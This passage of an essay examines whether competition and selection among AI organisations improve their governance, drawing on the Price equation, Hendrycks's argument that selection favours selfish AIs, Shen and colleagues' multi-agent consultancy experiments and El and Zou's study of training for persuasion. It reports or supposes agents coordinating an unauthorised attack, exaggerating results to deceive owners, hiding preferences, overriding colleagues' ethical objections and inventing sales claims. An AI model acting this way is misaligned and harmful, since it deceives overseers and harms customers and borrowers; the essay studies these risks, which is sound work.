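AI developers can also correct their systems before the market does. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, investigated and reported in August that hundreds of agents had coordinated the attack, although OpenAI had meant to keep them separate from one another. The agents were not an AI organisation in Shen and colleagues' sense, because nobody had asked them to work as a group. Those that took part cooperated, so the case is closer to outward misalignment than to a group that fails because its members disagree.

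OpenAI responded by containing the agents and pausing some of its training, and a United States senator later opened an inquiry into the breach. There appears to be no record of OpenAI losing customers or revenue to rivals because of the attack.

Competition may still have played a part. OpenAI may have acted partly because it expected to lose customers otherwise, much as managers in competitive industries may work harder without waiting for their firms to fail. The pauses may also have delayed products and helped rivals in ways that nobody has measured. Three months is too short for many business customers to change suppliers, and because OpenAI intervened, the case cannot show whether doing nothing would have hurt it commercially.

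## Whether good governance is passed on

Competition improves an industry permanently only if new companies resemble the survivors. Suppose competition closes every metals company whose agents keep buying the same copper twice. If the founders of the next companies don't know why the old ones closed, they will make the same mistake, and competition will have to remove it again.

Competition can keep improving the average organisation only if there is also inheritance, meaning that new or copied organisations resemble, to some degree, the successful ones they descend from. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, illustrates this with stars in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be visible at any given time, so the stars in the sky tend to be long-lived. But new stars do not copy the old ones, so they last no longer than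 earlier stars did.

### The Price equation

In the early 1970s George Price, a population geneticist, published an equation that separates the effect of selection from the effect of imperfect copying. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, writes it as

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Here z is an organisation's score for some trait, such as the quality of its governance, and w is the number of successors it leaves, counting itself if it survives. A bar over a letter means the average, so Δz̄ is the change in the average score from one generation to the next. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of success and governance, which is positive if better-governed organisations leave more successors. Δz is the average score of an organisation's successors minus its own score, and E(w Δz) is the average of these differences after each is multiplied by the organisation's number of successors.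 The change in average governance, multiplied by the average number of successors, equals a selection term, Cov(w, z), plus a transmission term, E(w Δz).

Suppose half the metals companies score 8 for governance and half score 4, so the average is 6. Each well-governed company leaves three successors and each badly governed one leaves one. The covariance between governance score and number of successors is 2, and the average number of successors is 2, so selection alone raises the average score by 2/2 = 1 point. How much of this gain lasts depends on how closely the successors' governance resembles that of the companies they came from.

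| How new companies get their governance | Effect of selection | Effect of transmission | New average |
|---|---|---|---|
| They copy the parent exactly | +1 | 0 | 7 |
| They keep a quarter of the parent's difference from the average | +1 | −0.75 | 6.25 |
| They start from scratch | +1 | −1 | 6 |

Critics object that the equation is true by definition. Van Veelen and colleagues, whom Frank quotes, compare it to Johan Cruyff's advice to always score one more goal than the opponent. Frank agrees that it is true by definition and that it cannot forecast several generations ahead without further assumptions, but he values it because it separates selection from everything else that changes a population. Evidence is still needed to establish whether well-governed AI organisations leave more successors and whether those successors resemble them.

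Breeders use a simpler rule, which *Phylogenetic divergence of cell biological features* gives as

R = h² × S.

S is how far the average of the selected parents exceeds the average of the whole population, h² is the fraction of that difference passed to the next generation, and R is the resulting improvement. For organisations, inheritance replaces h². If the survivors' governance is 0.5 standard deviations better than average, the next generation improves by 0.05 standard deviations if inheritance is 0.1 and by 0.475 if it is 0.95.

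In nature too, strong selection can produce little change when inheritance is weak. *The role of selection and evolution in changing parturition date* followed red deer for 45 years and found that females that gave birth earlier in the year left more offspring. Selection favoured a birth date 1.37 days earlier per generation, but the heritability of birth dates was only 0.17, so the rule predicted a shift of about a quarter of a day.

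The difference between weak and strong inheritance grows if selection repeats. Suppose the survivors in each round are 0.5 standard deviations better than their generation, and whatever a new organisation does not inherit falls back to the original standard. The table shows the total improvement in standard deviations.

| Inheritance | After one generation | After ten generations | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
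| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.95 | 0.475 | 3.8 | 9.5 |

With an inheritance of 0.1, competition produces almost all the improvement it can within one generation, whereas with 0.95 the improvement accumulates across generations. The upper limit of 9.5 is unrealistic, because the organisations would become too similar for selection to continue at the same strength.

### Do firms resemble their successors?

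In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Nelson and Winter gave routines the role that genes play in biology. A routine is a settled way of doing something, such as ordering stock or deciding whom to hire. A firm retains its routines by carrying them out, so they can persist even if nobody could write them all down. Firms also search for new routines when profits are poor and keep the ones that work, so routines, unlike genes, can pass on what has been learned.

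Nelson and Winter also described routines as a truce. Members with different interests stop fighting over an issue once everyone knows how the firm handles it. A firm that opens a second plant can use the first as a template, but a rival imitating it has to guess at the parts it cannot see. Governance that works as a truce is therefore hard for outsiders to copy, because the written rules are only part of it.

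The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman were more doubtful that firms can change. They argued in 1984 that selection favours organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To be reliable, an organisation has to keep doing things the same way, which makes it rigid, and reorganising its core activities raises its risk of failing during the change. In their account, industries change mainly because new organisations replace old ones. The new organisations may be quite different from those they replace, even if each one changes little from year to year.

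Yudkowsky thinks corporations resemble their offspring too little to evolve much. A corporation gets much of its character from its senior people, who cannot work in both companies when it spins off a division. If companies bear little resemblance to their great-great-grandparents, the effects of selection cannot accumulate over more than about four generations. DNA copying introduces only about one error per hundred million bases per generation, so a gene with a 3 per cent advantage has time to spread over 768 generations, and later genes can build on it.

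He accepts that incompetent corporations go bankrupt. But bankruptcy provides only a few bits of information (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question), and a complex feature of a corporation may take hundreds of bits to specify. The people who design the feature have to supply the rest. On this view, a good approval rule in a metals company is mostly evidence that someone thought about how approvals should work.

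The essayist Gwern Branwen similarly argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that corporations vary and face selection but cannot replicate themselves. If they could, the descendants of one superb firm from 50 years ago might by now have taken over every industry. But a spin-off may lack whatever made its parent successful, and a newly acquired firm keeps its own character. Large firms also tend to become sluggish, so a firm may not even preserve its own qualities over time.

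Factories' productivity advantages fade, which partly supports him. About 70 per cent of an advantage carries over each year, so less than 3 per cent remains after ten years. His argument is weaker for retail chains, which have succeeded in replacing old shops with new ones. Their success suggests that a firm can reproduce itself fairly well when manuals and supply systems contain most of what a new branch needs.

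### Copying an AI organisation whole

AI organisations may be much easier to copy than human firms. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argues in *What fully automated firms will look like* that firms staffed entirely by AGIs could be "selected-for at unprecedented speed". He developed the essay with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. He says he is 25 per cent sure that it roughly describes how such firms will work.

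Patel argues that an AI firm could copy whole teams as well as individual workers. It could take a small group whose skills fit together well and set a thousand copies to work on different projects. It could also copy its managers, along with the knowledge and habits that make up its culture. He quotes Gwern's explanation of why human firms do not evolve, and replies that AI firms will not have that problem because they consist of code.

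A copy of the metals company could include its voting rule, its ledger, its agents' instructions and their records of past mistakes, so inheritance might be close to 1. But copying would preserve flaws in governance just as accurately, including the purchasing agent's preference for tonnage, unless somebody had noticed and removed them.

Rivals might not be able to make such copies. Patel expects firms to guard their models and data more closely once labour is easy to copy. His example is that General Motors can hire Tesla's engineers but cannot get Tesla's self-driving model, or the millions of hours of driving data used to train it, without stealing them. If so, good governance would spread mainly because the firm that had it grew, and much less because others imitated it.

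Patel does not think one firm will inevitably take over the whole economy, because a very large firm could drift away from what customers want, and market profits and losses would still test its internal plans. Copying a united workforce does not make it serve its owners. Patel expects conflict between managers and shareholders to get worse, because AI managers would know everything about the firm and shareholders almost nothing.

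Carl Shulman examined a similar possibility in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which considers computer emulations of human brains that their owners could copy like any other software. He argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related copies whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. Such a group could save a tested and trusted copy and go back to it whenever the running copies began to change. Shulman thought this unity might help solve global coordination problems but could also make the groups more dangerous to human values.

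The main objection to relying on copies is that they share flaws. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, notes that an agent might do better to create similar variants than perfect clones, because a competitor that finds a weakness in one clone knows that all the others have it too.

Suppose an owner runs 100 AI organisations, and each has a 2 per cent chance a year of meeting a fraudster who can ruin it. If they have unrelated weaknesses and meet fraudsters independently, about two fail in a typical year, and the owner can replace them with copies of the others. If all 100 are identical and the same fraudster can ruin every one, none fails in 49 years out of 50, and in the remaining year they all do. The average number of failures is the same, but when the identical organisations fail, there are no survivors to copy.

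Copying can also prevent selection by leaving no differences to select between. Yudkowsky points out that if the designers of self-copying microscopic machines encrypt the instructions so that any error makes them useless, all the working machines will be nearly identical and will reproduce at nearly the same rate. Likewise, a thousand exact copies of an AI organisation have perfect inheritance, but if none is better governed than the others, S in the breeder's rule is zero and selection produces no improvement. Cumulative selection needs both faithful copying and a steady supply of organisations that differ.

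### Selection inside and between organisations

So far each organisation has been copied or closed as a unit. If the agents inside an organisation can also multiply, selection among them may favour the opposite kind of agent to the kind that selection among organisations favours.

Suppose two AI organisations each have 100 agents that can copy themselves. In the first, 20 per cent of the agents are self-serving, and in the second, 80 per cent are. Self-serving agents divert shared resources into multiplying themselves. This waste slows the growth of every agent's numbers, so the loyal agents in each organisation multiply by 2 minus the fraction of its agents that are self-serving. The self-serving agents multiply by a factor 0.3 higher than the loyal agents in the same organisation.

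| | First organisation | Second organisation | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal agents | 80 → 144 | 20 → 24 | 100 → 168 |
| Self-serving agents | 20 → 42 | 80 → 120 | 100 → 162 |
| Self-serving share | 20% → 22.6% | 80% → 83.3% | 50% → 49.1% |

The share of self-serving agents rises in both organisations but falls overall, because the mostly loyal organisation grows to 186 agents and the other grows only to 144. Frank explains that the Price equation covers such cases if its selection term describes the groups and its transmission term describes the changes inside them. Here selection between the organisations lowers the self-serving share by 3.8 percentage points and selection inside them raises it by 2.9, so the overall share falls by 0.9 points.

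The fall does not last if the two organisations carry on. Under the same rules, the overall share reaches a low of about 47 per cent after four rounds and is back above 50 per cent after seven, because the proportion of self-serving agents in the first organisation keeps rising. The share stays down only if competition between organisations works faster than competition inside them. Frank (2011) similarly argues in *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* that, among living things, selection within groups dominates more when more rounds of it take place for each round of selection between groups.

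Frank also gives a model of how much internal competition to expect in the long run. A member's success is

w = (z/z_g) × (1 − z_g),

where z is how hard it competes with its colleagues and z_g is the average for its group. The fraction z/z_g is the member's share of what the group produces, and 1 − z_g is the amount produced, which falls as members put more effort into competing. Selection settles at

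z* = 1 − r,

where r is the fraction of all the variation in competitiveness that lies between groups and not within them. If the members of a group are no more alike than members of different groups, r is 0 and competition uses up everything the group could have produced. If each group consists of members that behave identically, r is 1 and selection favours no internal competition at all.

This supports Shulman's expectation that groups of copies would be united, so long as the copies also behave alike. Copies of one model with conflicting instructions would not count as alike in Frank's model. The result also depends on groups losing output when their members compete. If r is 0.9, internal competition settles at 0.1. But if something else limits what groups can produce, and competition therefore reduces output only a tenth as much, internal competition settles at about 0.53. This could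 happen in an AI organisation with a guaranteed contract, since infighting would hardly affect how much business it got.

### Central control of copying

The self-serving agents in the two organisations spread because each agent can start its own copies. An owner who controls the copying can remove that advantage.

| Who controls the copying | Overall self-serving share after one round |
|---|---|
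| Agents copy themselves | 49.1% |
| The owner copies all agents in an organisation at the loyal agents' rate | 44% |
| The owner closes the second organisation and replaces it with a copy of the first | 20% |

With the second method, the share of self-serving agents stays at 20 per cent in the first organisation and 80 per cent in the second, and the overall share falls only because the first grows faster. With the third, the owner can keep the share at 20 per cent indefinitely by always copying from a saved version of the first organisation. To get below 20 per cent, the owner would have to identify the self-serving agents and stop copying them.

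That may be difficult. If self-serving agents exaggerate their results and the owner copies the agents that report the best results, the self-serving agents will again multiply faster than the loyal ones. The extra 0.3 would then measure how well they deceive the owner.

An owner who looks only at profits selects for good governance indirectly. Suppose profits follow a bell curve and the owner keeps the more profitable half of a large number of organisations. The survivors' profits are about 0.8 standard deviations above average. If the correlation between profit and governance is 0.3, their governance is only about 0.24 standard deviations above average. Perfect copying would preserve that improvement but not increase it.

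### Natural selection or domestication?

Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection would shape AI whatever its developers intended. He relied on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection.

- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

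In his view, retention can occur without AI systems reproducing, because developers can adapt an earlier version or reuse its training data, and a new system can imitate an old one's behaviour. It can also occur when progress is very fast, because each version can still resemble the one just before it.

Hendrycks also argued that selection would favour selfish AIs, meaning systems that spread their own information at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so he expected it to do better in general. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on his paper, also calls an AI selfish if it helps people build more intelligent systems that they understand less well.

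This kind of selfishness could coexist with unity inside an AI organisation. Hendrycks thought selection among relatives and among groups would tend to make AIs cooperate with one another and compete with people, because AIs have far more in common with each other than with humans. He also warned that unchecked selection might leave AIs in perpetual conflict, so he did not confidently predict unity.

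In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. They object that Hendrycks starts from this minimal definition but draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave, yet breeders have made many breeds docile by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from reproducing.

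Boudry and Friederich call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems met this test when the two wrote their paper, because developers decided which systems to build, release and withdraw. In *The Selfish Machine*, a shorter account of the paper, Boudry (2025) contrasts dogs with house cats, which are only partly domesticated because most choose their own mates.

The study of red deer shows how much human control can matter. The breeder's rule predicted that births would move about two days earlier over the 45 years among females that died of natural causes, but it predicted no clear change among those that people culled.

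Domestication does not guarantee safety. Boudry and Friederich point out that breeders have produced fighting dogs, and that an army could select AI systems for lethality. A planner could breed a metals company that cheats its customers efficiently, and the company's agents might work together very well.

Traits also spread differently in planned development than in biological evolution. Companies borrow ideas from competitors and redesign products in large leaps, which makes lines of descent hard to trace. Boudry and Friederich conclude that natural selection explains less in such cases. For governance, however, borrowing may be an advantage, because a badly governed organisation can adopt a useful approval rule without a better-governed one having to replace it.

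Hendrycks anticipated part of this reply. He argued that people under competitive pressure select whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices may differ little from natural selection. A developer who refuses to build selfish agents may lose to one who is willing to build them. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition need not have this effect. They cite aviation and nuclear power, which became safer as customers and regulators demanded safety. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has many more uses and its inner workings are hard to understand.

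An AI system might also understand which traits its breeders want and pretend to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that such a system would already need selfish aims, so deception cannot explain where those aims came from. This is a fair answer to a theory about the origin of selfishness, but it does not help the metals company much. The purchasing agent got its preference for tonnage from its developers' rewards, before any competition between companies began, and the agent could have a reason to hide that preference from an owner who is choosing which agents to copy.

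Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money, blind selection could favour the ones that best preserved themselves. Highly intelligent systems might instead plan their own development, in which case selection would not be blind even without people. Boudry writes that Hendrycks's paper made him take evolutionary scenarios more seriously, while Friederich now worries less about them but still fears other kinds of AI disaster.

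Control can also be partial, as it is with cats. An owner might choose which AI organisations to open and close but let the agents inside them rent servers and start new agents without asking. Selection inside the organisations would then favour the agents best at multiplying, even though the owner controlled selection between them.

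## What competition rewards besides internal unity

Even if competition removed every AI organisation with internal conflicts, the survivors could still treat people badly. A united company that sells low-grade copper as high-grade could survive as long as its customers kept paying. The survivors' conduct would depend largely on whether harmful conduct is profitable.

### Consultancies and software teams

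The most direct evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, who gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to AI organisations running on the same model. Ten tasks were requests to a consultancy, each modelled on conduct that a United States federal agency had taken action against. In one, a bank wanted more profit from its loans. The consultancy's agents, acting as managers, specialists and interns, emailed one another, and one of them wrote the final proposal. The other two tasks went to a software team. One was to build a news recommender that would attract views, using a collection in which false stories drew more views on average. The other was to build a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

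Seven language models scored each consultancy proposal from 1 to 7 for business value and, separately, for ethics. The ethics scale was adapted from Anthropic's published constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave. For the software tasks, the researchers ran the finished programs on new data and counted the views, costs, false stories and missed cases of sepsis.

In its request, the bank mentioned that its most profitable borrowers often came from low-income households and certain minority communities. A single Claude Opus 4.1 agent refused to target them and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances. An organisation of Opus 4.1 agents proposed finding such borrowers by postcode and selling them loans designed to be refinanced after 18 months. Shen and colleagues report average scores for this task on a scale from 0 to 1. The single agent scored 0.1 for business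 and 1.0 for ethics, while the organisation scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics.

Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents using Opus 4.1 scored 2.92 points higher than organisations on the 1-to-7 ethics scale. Part of the gap came from refusals, which earned very high ethics scores and were more common among single agents. Without refusals, the gap was 2.27 points, about 78 per cent as large.

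Language models' ratings might depend more on careful wording than on good conduct, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which system had written each one. The raters judged what would happen if a company followed each proposal. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings averaged 0.72 for single agents and 0.38 for organisations, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the language models. The gap was smaller in the human ratings but in the same direction. Only one person rated each proposal, and the raters were not ethicists.

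The tasks were designed to set profit against good conduct, so they do not show how often the two conflict in ordinary business. The business scale also gave lower scores to any proposal that replaced the client's problem with a more ethical one, so a principled refusal was almost certain to score badly. A real client, however, might pay well for advice that helped it avoid legal action.

### When a failure of correction pays

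Dividing the work hid the ethical question from many agents. Those with narrow jobs, such as searching the web or projecting revenue, did them without considering what the proposal was for. Agents with broader roles raised objections, but their colleagues ignored them or shut them out. Other agents settled for a caveat. In one proposal, they added a "Defensible Practice Score" to check that the paperwork was complete instead of blocking the harmful plan. Shen and colleagues suggest that agents trained to be helpful tend to accommodate one another.

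In one run of the news task, one agent promised in the documentation to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked false stories higher. Neither noticed the contradiction. False stories made up 88 per cent of the team's 50 recommendations, which drew 4.1 million views. For a single agent that penalised false stories, the figures were 20 per cent and 2.7 million views.

This team was internally misaligned, since one member's work defeated another's stated aim, but it attracted about 50 per cent more views than the single agent. At the task's rate of 10 cents a view, the extra views were worth $140,000. Both systems exceeded the task's limit of 5 per cent false stories, so the team would earn more overall only if its penalties exceeded the single agent's by less than $140,000.

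The first step of the selection argument fails in a case like this. Internal misalignment does not cost an organisation money if it disables the part that restrained profitable harm. A rival that repaired its internal communication, so that its code followed its documented aim, would lose views to the team that had not, so competition for views would preserve the misalignment.

Unity did bring an advantage in a further test of 90 consultancies, which varied in structure and in how many agents had instructions to ignore ethics. The researchers looked for the consultancies with the best trade-offs between ethics and business scores, meaning that no other consultancy beat them on one score without doing worse on the other. In every one of these, either all the agents had the instructions or none did. The teams without the instructions scored high on ethics and low to moderate on business, and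 the teams with them did the reverse. A market that rewarded only business results would favour the teams that ignored ethics, much as Hendrycks expected.

The results also depend on the model. The table shows how much higher or lower organisations scored than single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
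| Consultancy | +0.550 | −0.483 | +0.062 | −0.045 |
| News recommender | +0.087 | −0.142 | +0.098 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | −0.154 | +0.013 | −0.007 |

With the newer model, both the ethics gap and the business advantage almost disappeared in two of the three settings. Training individual agents better can therefore improve an organisation's conduct, though not reliably, since the ethics gap in the news task did not change. But by these estimates, a consultancy of Opus 4.5 agents scored 0.575 lower on business than one of Opus 4.1 agents, so clients who chose by that score would pick the Opus 4.1 consultancy even though it was less ethical.

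Results for the three other models were mixed. The paper's main text reports comparably large gaps for Claude Sonnet 4, but its appendix reports similar business scores for single agents and organisations under ordinary instructions. Organising GPT-4.1 into a team made little difference to its ethics scores, which were low either way. GPT-5-mini agents often failed to send emails in the right format, and single agents did better business than organisations. All five models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

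### Training for sales, votes and attention

Competition can also affect conduct through training, if developers reward a model for whatever the public chooses. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, simulated this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches, election campaign statements and social media posts about news stories. An audience of 20 characters, all played by GPT-4o mini, read two versions of each text and chose between them. One training method taught the models to imitate the versions most of the audience preferred. A second also taught them to predict the audience's comments.

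The researchers then used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. The table gives results for the second method. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points.

| Task and model | Gain | False content before | False content after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
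| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Instructions to stay truthful did not prevent the increases. In one case, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour also rose for both models. The only decrease was in Llama's disinformation on social media.

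The paper's headline figures are relative increases, which can make a small change look large. Its "188.6% more disinformation" is the rise from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent in the table. The paper also reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales alongside a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, although the two figures come from different training methods.

False claims can explain only part of the trained Llama model's success at selling. The model won about 559 of every 1,000 comparisons, 59 more than an even split. GPT-4o found misrepresentation in about 26 of every 1,000 pitches. With an even split, 13 of those 26 would have won anyway, so even if all of them won, they would account for only 13 of the 59 extra wins. Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, most of the gain came from pitches that were more persuasive without being false, so a seller could give up the false claims and keep most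 of its advantage.

The simulated customers could not inspect the product, return it or warn anyone else, so dishonesty had no later consequences. A test with real people gives the sales result limited support. They preferred the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 comparisons, but they too judged only descriptions and never used a product they had bought. Each model worked alone, so the falsehoods arose without any conflict between agents.

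### Can groups that serve people keep up?

Advantages in individual sales or proposals might add up over many years. In 2021 Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano, two AI safety researchers, debated whether groups devoted to growth would outcompete groups that also cared about people. Critch imagined two societies that both wanted to preserve human values. In the first, a subculture begins to put efficiency ahead of those values, for example by building fully automated companies. Each step is too small to alarm anyone, but the society becomes more productive and starts to threaten the second. The second society then permits a similar subculture. The leaders eventually want to stop this process, but by then they no longer can.

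Christiano asked why the subculture would win, since people who care about human welfare can also invest to have more influence later. They would have to spend some money on people in the meantime, but he thought a small fraction of their initial wealth could pay for a rapidly rising quality of life.

Suppose two groups of AI organisations have $1 trillion each, and their investments grow by 10 per cent a year. The first group reinvests everything. The second puts 1 per cent, or $10 billion, into a fund for people, which earns the same return, and reinvests the rest. The fund can pay out $500 million after a year and raise the payment by 5 per cent every year for ever. The second group's remaining money grows as fast as the first group's, so it always has 49.7 per cent of the two groups' combined investments, not counting the fund. If it instead gave away 1 per cent of its wealth every year,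 its share would take about 457 years to fall to 1 per cent.

Critch agreed that the long-run cost of supporting humans was tiny, but he was more worried about speed in the early stages. In his scenario, an automated chief executive at first meets the board regularly to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to act without meetings, as other boards are doing. Each board would prefer that they all stop doing this, but they fail to agree.

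A lasting slowdown matters more than a one-off gift. Suppose two companies start with the same amount of money and grow by 10 per cent a month. If waiting for the board cut one company's growth to 9 per cent, it would have half as much money as the other after 76 months. How much growth a company loses to human control therefore depends on how often its agents have to wait and how long people take to respond.

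Christiano replied that an AI chief executive is a central example of a misaligned system if it keeps the board happy while drifting away from what the board really wants. An aligned system could keep accumulating money and still use it as the shareholders wished. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree, with each board accepting a little less of it in exchange for speed. Part of their disagreement was about the remedy. Christiano expected more from improving each system's alignment with its owner, while Critch expected more from helping companies and countries reach agreements.

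Critch and Christiano also disagreed about whether growth-seeking organisations would cooperate. Critch drew on Dai's idea that groups with shared values coordinate more easily, and suggested that the growth-seeking parts of rival societies might work together better than the societies themselves. Christiano objected that American manufacturers who freely shared their methods with Chinese ones would do worse than those who sold theirs. His objection is strong because two companies can both want to grow without sharing a goal, since each wants its own growth. Critch answered that fast negotiators could still find deals that benefited both sides.

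Carl Shulman, who joined the debate, thought governments would intervene. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan together produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. He argued that these few powers could slow down and still stay ahead of smaller rivals, and that honest AI advisers would warn them of the danger. Critch nevertheless saw at least a 10 per cent chance that competing societies would gradually give up control until humanity died out this century.

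### When rivals keep one another honest

Competition can also protect people from harmful AI, even if none of the competitors aims to serve their interests. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a user who consults several AI providers with different biases. The main condition is that the user's values must be close to some weighted average of the providers' values (a point in their convex hull).

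In their example, a doctor asks AI systems, each backed by a drug company, which drug to prescribe. There are two drugs and two equally common types of patient, which the systems can tell apart but the doctor cannot. Each system scores a drug by how much it helps the patient, but also adds 3 points for its own company's drug and subtracts 3 for the other.

| | Value to the patient | Value to provider A | Value to provider B | Average of A and B |
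|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type, drug A | 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| First type, drug B | 8 | 5 | 11 | 8 |
| Second type, drug A | 8 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
| Second type, drug B | 4 | 1 | 7 | 4 |

Acting alone, each provider would recommend its own drug to everyone, and the average benefit would be 6, compared with 8 from the best advice. But the two providers' biases cancel, so the average of their values exactly matches the patient's values.

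Suppose the doctor tests both providers and signs a contract with the one whose advice works better. If both push their own drugs and the doctor picks provider A, everyone gets drug A, which is worth an average of 3 to provider B. Provider B could win the contract by switching to honest advice, which would raise its average to 8. Provider A could not win the doctor back with biased advice. The same reasoning applies whenever the biases cancel. Better advice then raises the average of the providers' values, so at least one provider gains by offering it.

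In practice, biases may cancel only roughly. Let ε be the largest difference between the user's values and the closest weighted average of the providers' values, allowing for a constant offset. Collina and colleagues show that in every Nash equilibrium of this contest, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned provider.

The protection weakens if the providers share a bias. Suppose taking no drug is worth 9 to every patient but only 3 to each provider, because neither company makes a sale then. Then ε is 3, and the theorem allows the doctor's result to be up to 6 points worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser. The providers can settle on recommending the better drug, worth 8, and neither has a reason to mention that patients would do better without one.

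The researchers tested whether combinations of imperfect models come closer to a person's values than any single model does. They used 100 variations of a prompt to judge 1,000 ethical scenarios, with the original prompt's judgements as the target. The best weighted combination had about 52 per cent less error than the best single variation. When the target was people's average film ratings, the reduction was over 70 per cent, but a simple average did worse than the best single model, so the weights matter. These tests show that a suitable combination can exist, but not that the biases of real AI companies cancel out.

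The theorem also assumes that the user knows how each provider's system behaves and draws the right conclusions from its advice. El and Zou's simulated shoppers knew much less, since they saw only the two pitches. More seriously, the theorem protects the user, who may not be the person at risk. In the loan task, the user is the bank. Providers competing to serve a bank that wanted only profit would offer it the most profitable plan, even if that plan harmed borrowers.

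### Making harm cost more than it earns

Outward misalignment becomes a disadvantage when its expected cost exceeds what it brings in. If harmful conduct earns an extra G a month, it stops paying when

p × (L + B) > G,

where p is the monthly chance of discovery, L is the fine and compensation that follow, and B is the value of the customers who then leave.

Suppose the metals company earns an extra $40,000 a month by selling low-grade copper as high-grade, and the chance of discovery is 2 per cent a month. If no customers would leave, the fine must exceed $2 million to deter the fraud. The company has only $1 million, so the threat of a fine is too weak unless the owner or an insurer must pay the rest. An owner who has kept a copy of the organisation could let the company go bankrupt and start again with the same agents.

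Penalties can be very large. Among the cases behind the consultancy tasks, Shen and colleagues list a $335 million settlement by Countrywide Financial over discriminatory lending and up to $14.7 billion for Volkswagen over cheating in emissions tests. But they note that regulators have acted against several firms for each of these practices, so the risk did not deter them all. Delay also weakens the threat. If the penalty comes five years after honest rivals start losing sales, some of them may have closed by then.

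El and Zou note that deception usually harms the public, while the organisation responsible may pay only if it is found liable. American law prohibits deceptive sales practices, and they think the invented claim about silicone could break it. But a false claim in 26 pitches out of 1,000 is easy to miss, and a customer who paid a few dollars for a watch case has little reason to sue.

Buyers can punish an organisation that harms them if they can detect the harm and go elsewhere. A manufacturer that tests every delivery of copper would soon drop the dishonest company. The bank in the loan task has less reason to complain, because the harm falls on its borrowers. If the bank had to compensate borrowers for harm it caused by following the consultancy's advice, it would have a reason to prefer a consultancy whose agents refuse such work, and refusing would no longer be a commercial weakness.

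Audits can make discovery more likely, provided they examine what the whole organisation does. An auditor who tested Opus 4.1 on its own on the loan task would have seen it refuse. An auditor who read only the news team's documentation would have found a promise to minimise misinformation, but running the program would have shown that 88 per cent of its recommendations were false. The loan proposal included a plan to prepare justifications for regulators. If auditors accept such paperwork as proof of good conduct, competition will favour the organisations with the most convincing paperwork.

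Suppose an audit costing $10,000 a month raises the chance of catching the metals company from 2 to 5 per cent. The expected cost of a $1,000,000 penalty would then be $50,000 a month, more than the $40,000 the company gains by cheating. But a dishonest company would not volunteer for the audit, and an honest one that paid for its own would have higher costs than its rivals. The audit would help the honest company only if customers paid more for audited copper or the law required every seller to be audited.
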